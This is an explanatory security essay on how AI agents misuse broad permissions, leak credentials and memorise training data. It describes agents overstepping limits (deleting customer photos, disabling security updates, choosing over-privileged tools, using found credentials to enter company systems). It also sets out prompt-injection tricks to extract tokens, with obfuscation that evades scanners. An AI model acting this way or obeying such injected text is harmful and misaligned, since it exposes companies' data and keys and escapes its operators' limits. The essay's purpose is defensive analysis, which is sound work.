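An audit log usually records which account did something, what it did, when, and whether the system allowed it. In the purchasing scenario, the log accurately records that the agent's account approved the payment and had permission to do so. A log at Tymshare would have shown the compiler writing to a file in its own directory, as it did every day.

The log does not record whose words led to the action. The photo company could record everything in the triage agent's context, and an investigator who compared the hostile report with the change to the upload code would probably notice the fake company policy. But somebody first needs a reason to look, and a change by an account that edits code all day is not suspicious. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance also warns that useful signals are hard to find in records of agents' reasoning, which are long and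 repetitive. Even a complete record shows only what the model read, so an investigator has to infer which part of it caused the action.

Tracing a mistake becomes even harder when several agents share a task. The guidance describes a mistaken payment handled by separate agents for planning, finding information and carrying out the transaction. Afterwards, nobody can tell which step went wrong. Many organisations can't even tell whether an agent was involved. In a survey reported in Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish AI agent activity from human activity.

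### Harm without an attacker

Broad permissions are also dangerous when everyone involved is honest. Suppose a user of the photo application reports that uploads are slow. The triage agent finds a storage folder with thousands of old customer photos, mistakes them for leftovers from its own tests, and deletes them to free up space. The cloud key allowed the deletion, although none of the agent's tasks required it. This is a safety problem rather than a security problem, but a narrower key would still have prevented it.

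An agent can also follow its instructions too literally. The Five Eyes guidance gives the example of an agent that is told to keep a system running as much as possible and turns off security updates because they require a restart. The goal was reasonable, but the designers didn't expect the agent to pursue it that way.

Several studies from 2026 tested whether models use more access than they need when nobody is attacking them. Yang, Bu and colleagues (*When Lower Privileges Suffice*, 2026) gave 11 models a choice of six tools in 544 simulated scenarios. All six could do the job, but three had more privileges than necessary. To answer a question about a calendar, for example, a model might choose between a tool that only reads the calendar and one that can also open emails and files. The narrow tools sometimes failed with a temporary fault, such as a connection error, that extra privileges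 would not fix.

Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, used a tool with excessive privileges in 64.9% of scenarios, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The models chose broad tools more often after failures. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in 5 scenarios, switched to one after trying one narrow tool in another 13, and switched after trying two in another 35, even though a third narrow tool was still available. An agent that behaves well in a demonstration may therefore start to use its wider permissions when another company system fails.

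*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for ten models. Each model received a written description of a task's limits and a list of at least 56 tools, and had to choose the tools for a request. The models went beyond the smallest sufficient set between 44% and 61% of the time. This standard is strict, because one unnecessary tool counts as a failure even if it is no more powerful than the others, and the models were not told to limit their access. But failure rates were still 35.5% to 52.7% in a simpler test, where the model chose one of 20 task descriptions and a choice counted as excessive only if it carried more privilege than necessary. Almost all of the failures in that test were due to excessive privilege.

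Vague requests seem to make the problem worse. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found that all seven models tested retrieved more private data than the user had authorised, and that the specificity of the request was the best predictor of how much extra data they retrieved. People often give agents vague requests because an agent saves little time if the user has to spell out every step.

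Showing models how much privilege each tool has helps somewhat. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), larger models given this information chose powerful tools prematurely about half to two thirds less often. Most models still used the powerful tools after the standard ones had failed, so the study concludes that companies also need to enforce limits.

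### Is this just an old problem?

Companies also give conventional programs too much access. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 conventional cloud applications. Their developers had granted them 538,390 permissions, but the applications needed only 1,896. Some extremely broad grants inflate the total, but the median application still had nine permissions and needed one. The causes are much the same as for agents. A broad grant is quicker to write than a precise one, and a program with too much access works well until someone attacks it.

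Excessive access in training and serving systems is a conventional security problem, although these systems can reach unusually large amounts of valuable data. The service agents in Vertex AI are ordinary over-privileged accounts, and Google's advice to replace them would suit any cloud service. The confused deputy problem also predates language models. Hardy's example was a compiler, so a program can be a confused deputy without understanding English.

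It is harder to work out what an agent needs than what these programs need. The study of cloud applications could calculate how many permissions each one required because a conventional program's code determines which services it calls. An agent's needs depend on text that nobody has written yet. The photo company can examine last year's reports and remove rights the agent never used, but next week's report may legitimately require one of them.

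Excess permissions are also easier to abuse when a system takes instructions in ordinary language. If a conventional program has permission to delete a database but no code that does so, an attacker usually has to find a flaw and take control of the program before the permission is useful. Tymshare's compiler, for example, could be tricked into overwriting the wrong file, but a customer couldn't have persuaded it to rewrite the company's software. An agent with a command line can combine its permissions in ways no programmer specified, so an attacker may only need to make a convincing request.

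An agent is more like an employee than a service account, because it interprets instructions and can misunderstand them or be tricked. Companies limit what employees can do for the same reasons. Oso's *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are* argues that agents will use the access that people leave untouched. Oso's data covers only people, so it cannot show this, but the tests of over-privileged tool choice make it plausible. An agent also works much faster than an employee and can repeat a mistake hundreds of times before anyone notices. Text that tricks one copy of an agent will often work on every other copy, whereas a fraudulent email fools only some employees.

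## How do passwords and keys reach a model, and how do they leak?

The triage agent's access token starts in an environment variable, outside the model's context. But an agent works by running commands and reading what they print, and many ordinary commands print credentials.

### From an environment variable to the provider's servers

While the access token is in the environment, any program that runs under the agent's account can read it. A secret scanner, a program that searches text for credentials, wouldn't flag it there. Scanners mostly search code repositories for long random strings and known formats, such as the letters "glpat-" at the start of a GitLab access token. They don't normally check environment variables, where the company meant the token to be.

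Suppose one of the agent's tests can't connect to the cloud account. The model requests a command that lists all the environment variables, as a programmer might to check for a misspelt name. The output includes the access token and the cloud key, so the surrounding program adds both to the context. The model can repeat them in anything it writes later in the task, including a command, a line of code or a reply to the user who reported the crash. A repository scanner would not detect this, because no file in the repository has changed.

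No attacker is needed to expose credentials. The personal blog rentierdigital lists several everyday commands that print them, including ones that display a settings file or retrieve an access token from GitHub's command-line program.

Where the credentials go depends on where the model runs. If the photo company runs its downloaded model on its own machines, the credentials stay there. If it has since switched to a hosted model that resists prompt injection better, the surrounding program sends the context to the provider's servers, and usually sends all of it again at every step. If a command prints the access token in the fifth of forty steps, the token is then sent with each of the remaining thirty-five. Encryption protects the token in transit, but the provider has to decrypt the text to run the model. The provider's rules determine how long it keeps the text and which of its staff can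 read it. A repository scanner does not examine these requests.

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case that the security company NordLayer observed. An engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed changes to a program. The project's instructions told the assistant to get a GitLab access token from a configuration file, which also contained passwords for the company's production systems and credentials for its personnel system. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, each time sending the contents to an outside AI service. Later, in a copy of the project that lacked the file, it read all of the computer's environment variables instead and exposed more credentials.

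An ordinary program might also load that whole file to get one value, but the other values would stay in the computer's memory, whereas the assistant sent them to another company. It eventually pointed out the mistake itself and recommended replacing the credentials. TechRadar reports no misuse of the passwords, and a single case can't show how often this happens. NordLayer also sells AI Scout, the monitoring product that recorded the sessions.

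### Session logs, live displays and screenshots

Many agents keep a log so that users can resume a task or find out what went wrong. According to rentierdigital, Claude Code writes each session to a plain text file, including every message, tool request and result. If the triage agent does the same, its access token is now on disk in a second place. Anyone who can read that user's files or has a copy of the backups can find it, and so can malware. A scanner could recognise the token by its format, but only if somebody set it to scan the log folder.

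Some products also let staff watch an agent as it works. Pellera's *Threat Intel Report 2026 May* (2026) describes a flaw in one such display for a cloud agent. The service sent every event to everyone connected, without checking which customer they belonged to. Outsiders could see the agent's commands and their output, including passwords in plain text. In the researchers' test environment, the output of routine tasks included credentials for live web applications, and the customer had no record of anyone watching. The missing check is a conventional, fixable mistake, but it was more serious because the agent's output contained credentials.

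Agents that operate a web browser or test an application also take screenshots. Glow, another security company, found more than 13,000 internal screenshots that agents had published. A screenshot of an internal page can reveal a customer's details or a password, but a scanner that searches text will miss them unless another program first extracts the text from the picture.

### The "don't ask again" file

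Agents can also save credentials in their settings. Suppose an engineer at the photo company uses Claude Code on her laptop. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's manual mode asks before running most commands, and she can approve a command once or allow it from then on. After a dozen requests, she stops reading them closely. One command, which downloads a list of closed bug reports, contains an access token. She chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", and Claude Code saves the exact command, including the token, in a settings file in the project folder. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* shows a saved command of this kind, with a dummy access token.

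At this point only people and programs with access to her laptop can read the file, but anyone can if she publishes the project folder. The security company Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories and found 104,185 copies of the file. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that 1,122 of them, about 1.1%, held at least one real secret. Those files contained 1,379 different secrets, including 379 database passwords, 43 logins for public servers and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. The total rises to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories when it includes older versions of the file, settings that teams share on purpose and saved conversations with agents.

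Apiiro did not test whether the credentials still worked, though one organisation confirmed that its key had been live. Most of the files belonged to individual developers, but 63 organisations were affected too. One was a database company whose own cloud key, with management access, was in the file.

Two conventional scanners, Gitleaks and TruffleHog, together flagged 907 of the 1,122 files, or 81%, and missed the other 215. Gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog 643, but only 300 files were flagged by both. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* gives Apiiro's explanation, which is that a cloud key has a recognisable format, while a password typed into a command is often an ordinary word in an ordinary line of text. Apiiro decided which strings counted as real secrets, and it has an interest in the result because its *Secrets Security* page advertises a rival to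 such scanners.

Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that when the program creates the file, it tells Git, the software that tracks changes to code, to ignore it. He concluded that people must have created the exposed copies by hand and added them to their repositories. Apiiro answered that this protection is stored in the developer's personal settings rather than in the project, so it doesn't cover, for example, a copy of the project on another machine. In 539 of the 1,105 affected repositories, Claude co-authored the commit (a saved set of changes) that altered the file. This shows that Claude often took part, but not that it decided to include the file.

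Apiiro reproduced the problem with two current models and attributed it to the surrounding program, Claude Code, rather than the models. This makes it easier to fix than prompt injection, because programmers can change the code that saves the command. Still, users had been reporting it since August 2025. Cherny said his team was looking into basic secret scanning. He also recommended Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews commands instead of the user, but agreed with a reader that the same leak could happen there.

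The file also spreads outside GitHub, including through npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages that programmers install in their own projects. According to bdtechtalks, in *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*, the security company Lakera scanned about 46,500 npm packages and found the file in 428 of them. Live credentials appeared in 33 files across 30 packages. That is roughly one file in 13, compared with one in 93 in Apiiro's search. Lakera's sample is small, and the two companies may have counted different things as secrets, so neither rate is a reliable estimate for agents in general.

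### Keys that people give to agents

Developers put many of these secrets in front of the agent themselves. Coding agents start each session by reading an instruction file that explains how the project works. Radware's *The New .env* examined secrets in these files and found that a person had typed in the key in more than eight out of ten cases, usually to get a tool running. Radware sells security products too, but this finding reflects more on people than on agents. A key in an instruction file enters the context with the first request, before the agent has run any commands.

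Secrets also commonly leak through the configuration files that connect agents to their tools through MCP. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub during 2025. GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when it found them. The others may include keys it could not test. Part of the fault lies with official setup guides, some of which showed developers how to write the key directly into the file.

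### Do coding agents leak more secrets than people?

GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024 and the largest annual increase it had recorded. That sounds as if developers had become more careless. But the number of public commits grew by 42.7% in the same year, so the number of secrets per commit changed by a factor of

1.34 / 1.427 ≈ 0.94.

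In other words, it fell by about 6%. Developers leaked more secrets in 2025 because they published much more code. AI may have caused some of that growth by helping people write code faster and letting beginners build programs, but we can't tell how much from the total.

GitGuardian also found that 3.2% of commits naming Claude Code as co-author contained a secret, compared with an average of 1.5% for public commits in general. The Claude Code commits made up 0.4% of all commits and 0.9% of the leaks. If they had leaked at the average rate, the year's total would have been about 0.5% lower, or roughly 140,000 fewer secrets. The total rose by about 7.3 million over 2024, so even if Claude Code caused the whole difference, it explains very little of the rise. Other assistants may also have contributed.

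The doubled rate may not be Claude Code's doing at all. From April onwards, its commits had about twice as many lines as human ones, and more lines offer more places for a key. Dividing the ratio of the leak rates by the ratio of the sizes gives

(3.2 / 1.5) / 2 ≈ 1.07,

so the rate per line was nearly the same. This adjustment is rough, and it could also hide a real effect. If people who use an agent publish more code at once because they review less of it, then large commits are one of the ways in which agents cause leaks.

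The two groups of commits also came from different people working on different projects. Someone who uses an agent to build a first application over a weekend may connect it to five online services, each with a key, while an experienced programmer who corrects a spelling mistake in an old library needs no keys. Some developers also remove the label or use assistants that don't add one. Their commits count as human, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

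In GitGuardian's monthly figures, the rate for Claude Code peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August 2025, about 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 by December, the same as the human rate. GitGuardian links the fall to a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that model came out in late September, after the rate had apparently started to drop. The users had also changed, since labelled commits grew from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December. The annual figure of 3.2% must use a different count from the monthly figures, because a yearly average can't be higher than the worst month, which was 3.1%.

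Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* suggests that teams now build and connect software faster, and publish working prototypes before anyone has decided where to store the keys. That explanation fits these numbers better than the idea that the assistant is careless. GitGuardian's comparison shows little more than that secrets and agents often appeared together in mid-2025. To find out whether agents cause leaks, researchers could give similar developers the same tasks, randomly assign some of them to use an agent, and count the keys in the results.

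### Old keys that still work

Developers leaked keys long before they had coding agents. Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019) published the first large long-term analysis of secrets on GitHub. They followed new public commits for nearly six months and also examined a snapshot of 13% of open-source repositories. They blamed common habits, such as writing a key directly into the code, for frequent accidental leaks. Developers make the same mistake when they put keys in instruction files and MCP settings.

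A leaked key is much more dangerous if it never expires. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. Of the problems it flagged for its customers, 60.4% were secrets that had been in use for too long. Owners often hesitate to replace a key because they don't know which programs depend on it. The owner has to cancel a leaked key with the service that issued it, because even if the key is deleted from the code, Git keeps every earlier version and other people may have copies.

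Storing many copies of the same secret is also an old problem. The Shai-Hulud 2 attack spread through malicious npm packages and collected secrets from the computers that installed them. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 of these machines and found 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places. Each secret that still worked appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files and the output of earlier programs. The attack did not collect the folders where agents keep their memory, so those folders may hold more copies.

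The photo company could have avoided many of these leaks through ordinary security practices, by keeping keys out of files and using credentials that expire quickly. But agents add a further risk because they copy secrets into contexts and logs as a normal part of their work, often without anyone deciding to share them. Ordinary programs sometimes log passwords too, but programmers can find and remove the line responsible, whereas no single line in the triage agent's code determines that its next command will list the environment variables.

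### Agents that use the credentials they find

An agent with a command line can put any credential it finds into its next command. The rights that the company assigned to the agent are therefore only part of its access. If G is this standing grant and A(c) is the access that a credential c provides, the agent can potentially reach

G ∪ A(c₁) ∪ A(c₂) ∪ …

where c₁, c₂ and so on are all the working credentials it can read. Suppose the photo company has narrowed the agent's cloud key, but an engineer left an administrator's key in the private code three years ago. If a test fails for lack of permission, the agent may find the old key and try again with it. The narrower key would then have protected very little.

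The agent would have a fair chance of finding a password or key. GitGuardian reports at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones, probably because developers feel safer leaving secrets in private code. The companies whose internal code it examined may not be typical, since they had a reason to look for secrets.

*AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke*, written by GitGuardian and published by Help Net Security, describes a test of how readily agents look for credentials. The researchers hid nine credentials in a simulated repository, some in old versions of files. Without providing a secret scanner, they ran ARTEX, a program in which agents carry out attacks to test a system's defences. In every run where the agent investigated the repository, it found eight of the nine, including a key that a developer had deleted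 one commit after it was added. The agent started searching within 13 seconds, even when asked only for a general security assessment.

The model in that test refused to use the credentials, but other models have used them. During a test in May 2026, Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems, two of them with a working credential from public code. Whether a model refuses depends on its training and on how it interprets its task, so the photo company can't rely on a refusal the way it could rely on a cancelled key.

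People may also help an agent get around a restriction. In a second case from NordLayer, an employee's assistant could not open the company's internal documentation through its official MCP connection. The employee asked whether a new access token might provide access instead, and the token worked. The employee may only have wanted to finish a job, but the token made the restriction ineffective.

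Attackers who use AI agents leave a company little time to cancel a leaked key. In a case Microsoft published in November 2026, an intruder's agent was taking data five minutes after it began searching GitHub for credentials. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos en cinco* (2026) notes that this was one observed attack, not an average. Even so, a security team that handles alerts once a day would be too slow to stop an attack like this one.

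### Persuading an agent to reveal a secret

An attacker can also get a key by asking the agent for it. Suppose a stranger reports a crash to the photo company and says that the developers always include the output of a certain command in their replies, to help users compare their systems. The command lists the environment variables, including the access token. If the model follows this supposed practice, it runs the command, receives the token in its context and writes it into a public reply.

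Asking an agent for a password may be enough to get it, whereas a customer of the online shop can't get its database password by typing a request into the search box. Microsoft (2026) found that a version of Claude Code that runs automatically on GitHub could expose secrets when it processed text from strangers, such as bug reports.

A scanner might catch the access token in the public reply, but only if the token appears in the format the scanner looks for. GitHub's own scanner searches comments and discussions as well as code. The stranger can avoid detection by asking the agent to write the token backwards or put a space after every letter, and can then easily turn the result back into a working credential.

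An employee who has never seen a password can't reveal it, however convincing a caller is. Likewise, the triage agent can't reveal an access token it has no way to read. Keeping the token out of its instructions is not enough. If the agent's commands inherit the environment that holds the token, someone can still persuade the agent to look it up.

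## What does a model retain of its training data?

A model memorises a training passage when it retains the passage and can later reproduce it. Training data often includes web pages and code in which people have left credentials such as access tokens. Hiding a token from the triage agent doesn't help if the model has already memorised it.

### How a model memorises a number

Much of what a language model learns is patterns, such as grammar, that help it predict many different passages. But no pattern predicts the digits of a stranger's bank account number, so a model can learn to predict them only by storing information about that number in its weights.

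*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) tested memorisation in a small model that predicted text one character at a time. The researchers added a single sentence containing a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news. The model had about 600,000 weights, too few to store the whole dataset. After training, they gave it the sentence up to the first few digits of the number, and it supplied the rest. They had stopped training before the model began to get worse at predicting new text, so overtraining, which developers often blame for memorisation, does not explain the result.

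### The exposure measure

A test that only checks whether the model completes the number would miss partial memorisation. Carlini and colleagues therefore defined a finer measure called exposure. The tester invents a random secret, known as a canary, and inserts it into the training data. After training, the tester ranks all the secrets that could have been inserted by how probable the model considers them. If R is the set of possible secrets, then

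exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank of the true secret).

There are 10⁹ possible nine-digit numbers, and log₂(10⁹) is about 29.9. If the true number ranks first, its exposure is 29.9 − 0, or about 30 bits. If it ranks thousandth, its exposure is 29.9 − 10.0, or about 20 bits. In the second case, an attacker who tries numbers in the model's order would find the true one on the thousandth guess. Without the model, it would take about 500 million guesses on average.

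When a model has memorised nothing, the true number is equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking. A rank halfway down gives an exposure of 1, so *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) treats values around 1 as a sign of no memorisation. The maximum exposure depends on the number of possible secrets. An exposure of 13 puts a four-digit PIN near the top of the ranking, but a nine-digit number behind about 120,000 others.

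A model can rank a secret as the most probable sequence and still not write it. In one experiment, the canary (a secret number planted in the training data) was the most probable of a billion possible numbers. It began with a 2, but the most probable first digit was 0, so choosing the most probable digit at each step would have produced a different number. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which still uses exposure, a measure based on this ranking, therefore tests separately whether the model's responses contain the secret.

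Exposure can also show that a model is fairly safe. Carlini and colleagues tested Smart Compose, a Google model that suggests how to finish sentences in emails and is trained on the emails of millions of people. They found no measurable memorisation of canaries as rare as one in a billion training sequences. Even after 10,000 insertions, a canary's exposure reached only 10. This made it about 1,000 times as likely as a random alternative, but still far too unlikely for an attacker to extract. By contrast, a translation model trained on just 100,000 pairs of sentences completely memorised a canary after four insertions.

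### What makes memorisation likelier

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) looked for memorised text in GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages. They generated 600,000 samples and picked out 1,800 that GPT-2 predicted suspiciously well, for example compared with a smaller model. Of these, 604 were exact copies of training text, and 16 of those copies contained private individuals' contact details.

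One training page listed many web addresses containing random characters, some repeatedly, which let researchers measure the effect of repetition. The largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion weights, reproduced every address that appeared at least 33 times. The medium model, with 345 million weights, reproduced half of the addresses they examined, and the smallest model reproduced none. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) also found a higher risk in larger models.

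A model reproduces more of its training data when it receives more of the preceding text. GPT-2 continued pi correctly for 25 digits when given the first few, and for 799 when the prompt also named the number. Carlini and colleagues found 273 of their passages by prompting GPT-2 with short snippets from the web. GPT-2 reliably reproduced none of these passages from the same snippet, but it reliably reproduced nearly all of them when the researchers supplied everything that preceded the passage in the sample. Somebody who already has part of a confidential record is therefore better able to extract the rest.

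*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) measured the effect of repetition in newer models. It gave each model 50 tokens from a training passage and checked whether the model wrote exactly the next 50. The table shows how often two of the models, Comma and OLMo 3, did so.

| Copies of the passage in the training data | Comma | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 to 9 | 1.1% | 0.9% |
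| 10 or more | 48.5% | 2.8% |

Comma's 48.5% comes from only 26 passages, but the small sample cannot explain such a wide gap between the two models. Repetition increased the risk in both, but a developer cannot tell how high the risk is from the number of copies alone. The kind of text may also matter, since a standard licence and a private letter are repeated for different reasons.

### How much current models reproduce

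Nobody knows exactly how much of its training data a language model memorises. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates of 0.1% to 10% of training sequences.

In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) used a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 to reconstruct *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* very closely from its first 500 tokens. They recovered smaller portions of less popular books, which probably have fewer copies in the training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) compared 200 books across 14 models and also found that how much was memorised varied widely. The largest Llama 3 models appeared to have memorised most of several books and all of a few.

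Commercial services add safeguards against reciting such text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these services in 2025 on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. They recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. For the Claude and GPT models, they first had to get around the safeguards. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

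A model can produce a training passage it has not memorised if the passage is predictable or the user has supplied it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) recommends comparing the passage with similar text that the model never trained on. This comparison matters more for a standard business letter than for most of a novel, which no model could guess.

The books show that weights can store long documents almost word for word. They are weaker evidence that weights would store a hospital record, because a famous novel appears in the training data many times and the record may appear only once. But a company that fine-tunes a model on its own records may train it on each one several times.

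### Live keys in web data

*Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes a search by Leon's employer, Truffle Security, for working credentials in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The company searched the December 2024 snapshot, which held 400 terabytes from 2.67 billion pages, according to ITPro's *12,000 API keys and passwords were found*. It found 11,908 credentials that still worked, the technology site The Stack reported. Programmers had often written the keys into forms and scripts that any visitor could read.

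The search found secrets in the archive, but it does not show whether DeepSeek's models or any others retained them. Developers filter web pages before training and may have removed many of these pages. However, SC Media UK's *Common Crawl LLM Training Dataset Exposes Thousands of API Keys, Passwords* reports that 63% of the secrets appeared on several pages, and repetition makes memorisation more likely.

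Models can reproduce strings that look like keys. Carlini and colleagues extracted 21 random sequences from GPT-2, each at least as hard to guess as a 15-digit number. One sequence was 87 characters long and appeared ten times in the training data, all in one document. GPT-2 also reproduced source code, including one whole file of 1,450 lines. In earlier work on exposure, they had extracted credit card numbers from a model trained on emails from the energy company Enron.

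A company can cancel a key that a model may have memorised, but it can't change a patient's diagnosis or a customer's home address.

### Why a model can't keep customers' records apart

Each order in the online shop's database has its own row, which includes the customer's number. When a customer opens her order history, the program requests only the rows with her number. If she closes her account, one command deletes those rows.

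Each training example slightly shifts a great many of a model's weights, and later examples shift the same weights again. No group of weights belongs to one customer, so a program can't filter for that customer's data and delete it, as it could with rows in a database. GPT-2 could still reproduce some web pages after their owners had removed them.

The developer could write the user's name in the context and instruct the model to reveal only that person's records. But an attacker can try to override that instruction with prompt injection, whereas the database's filter runs in ordinary code that a customer cannot override with a prompt.

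Suppose the photo company fine-tunes its model on 50,000 emails from customers. Let U(r) be the set of people who are allowed to see email r. If the model might reproduce any of the emails, the only people who can safely query it are those in

U(r₁) ∩ U(r₂) ∩ U(r₃) ∩ …

Each customer may see only her own emails, so only the support staff, who can open every message, should have access to a model trained on everyone's emails. The company shouldn't use this model for the triage agent, which answers strangers in public.

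The rule is cautious, because a model memorises only part of its training data. Google makes an exception for Smart Compose, which it lets millions of people use although the model learned from other people's emails. A company that wants to make a similar exception needs evidence like Google's, from canaries in its own training data, and the results apply only to the training method it tested.

### Removing duplicates and secrets before training

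Repetition makes memorisation more likely, so developers can remove duplicate documents before training. OpenAI did this for GPT-2, but it did not remove the repetitions inside the list of web addresses, which was a single document. Removing duplicate pages also fails when different pages contain the same key. Truffle Security found software firms that had used one key on several clients' sites. Developers therefore have to look for repeated passages as well as repeated documents, and a model may still memorise a passage that appears only once.

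Developers can also scan the data for secrets and personal details, but scanners miss some passwords, as they do in code repositories. Carlini and colleagues recommended both measures as a first line of defence but warned that some private data would always get through.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let M be a training algorithm that uses some randomness. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

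Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

In words, adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of getting any particular kind of model. Smaller values of ε give stronger protection. The probabilities can differ by a factor of at most about 1.1 with ε = 0.1, 2.7 with ε = 1, and 22,000 with ε = 10. The second number, δ, allows a further difference beyond that factor and should be close to zero.

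The definition puts a limit on what an attacker can learn about a secret. Suppose a random nine-digit number appears in one record. A model trained without that record has no information about the number, which therefore has a one in a billion chance of ranking first. For a model trained with the record, the chance is at most

e^ε / 10⁹ + δ.

With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, this is less than three in a billion. The guarantee holds for every attack on the model, including ones nobody has invented yet, so it is much stronger than a filter for known secrets.

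Differentially private training calculates how each example would change the weights, caps the size of that change, and adds random noise to the total. Carlini and colleagues tried simpler remedies, such as stopping training early or randomly switching off parts of the model during training, but these did not prevent memorisation. Only differential privacy eliminated it completely, and it made the model somewhat less useful.

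The method reduces accuracy because its noise hides whatever only a few records contain, including useful facts as well as secrets. A hospital's model might still recognise common illnesses but do worse on rare ones, where doctors may most need help. Carlini and colleagues add that the method lengthens training.

The guarantee covers the influence of one record, so it weakens when text is repeated across records. If a number appears in k records, the general bound replaces ε with kε. With ε = 1 and 33 copies, the probabilities could differ by a factor of e³³, or about 200 trillion, which gives a nine-digit number no protection. An email company can avoid this by treating all of one user's messages as a single record. Developers who train on web pages usually can't, as Carlini and colleagues point out, because nobody has labelled which pages contain details about the same person.

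### Unlearning

A customer may ask a company to delete her data after the company has trained a model on it. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on certain records. The sure way to do this is to delete the records and retrain the model from scratch, but few companies can afford to do that for every request.

Methods that use less computation continue training the model until it stops reproducing the unwanted text, but the text may still be in the weights. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how ChatGPT produced parts of *New York Times* articles it had memorised earlier after researchers fine-tuned it on other data. Ma and colleagues likewise undid the safeguards against reciting text in a Llama 3.1 model, and found that this required changing only a tiny fraction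 of the weights. Both experiments involved general safeguards rather than attempts to unlearn a particular record, but a company that tries to unlearn a record through fine-tuning runs the same risk of hiding it without removing it.

The company also cannot easily check whether unlearning has worked. As *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* points out, memorised data is in the model whether or not anybody extracts it. A test for exact copies can miss near copies, which could still reveal an address that a customer wanted deleted. For one passage in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, the measured chance of an exact copy was zero, but the chance of a copy with at most five small differences was 86%.

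### Keeping documents outside the model

The photo company could avoid most of these problems by leaving the emails in a database. When an employee asks about a refund, a search program finds the relevant emails she is allowed to open and adds them to the model's context. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Ordinary code checks her permissions before the model receives any text, so no question can make the model reveal an email that the program withheld. To delete an email, the company removes it from the database and the search index.

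Retrieval can still show people documents they aren't allowed to read if the permission check is missing or wrong. The search program usually has its own account, which can read every document because it has to index them all. If the program doesn't check what an employee may open, it fetches whatever the employee asks for, a flaw known as the confused deputy problem. Even a correct check may use outdated permissions. If the program copies everyone's permissions overnight, somebody who leaves the payroll team at noon can still search the payroll files until the next morning.

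A permission check also protects data only if the permissions are correct. Suppose a manager shared a spreadsheet of salaries with the whole company by mistake. Nobody noticed for years because nobody knew where to look. Then an employee asks what designers usually earn, and the search program correctly establishes that she may open the spreadsheet. Since workers don't use most of their permissions, many companies probably have forgotten files like this one.

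The program checks the permissions of the person who asks, but other people may read the answer. If a support manager asks the triage agent to look into a complaint and the agent replies on the public bug page, the reply could include details from emails that only the manager may see. The company therefore has to check the permissions of everyone who will receive the answer. It also has to be careful with saved conversations, because if it later trains a model on them, the emails they quote can end up in the weights after all.

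### Copying a model through its answers

A developer may also want to keep the weights secret, because training can be very expensive and a competitor would like to have the result for free. The competitor doesn't always need to break in to get them. If the toy spam filter reveals its scores, three ordinary queries are enough to recover the whole model. A message with no links or exclamation marks scores −2, which is one of the three weights. Adding one link raises the score to −1.1, so the weight for links is 0.9. Adding one exclamation mark instead raises it to −1.6, so the weight for exclamation marks is 0.4.

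Nobody can recover the billions of weights in a large language model with simple arithmetic, but a competitor can copy the model's behaviour through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using it to copy Claude. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 per account, which a busy customer could reach, so a limit on each account would not have stopped the copying.

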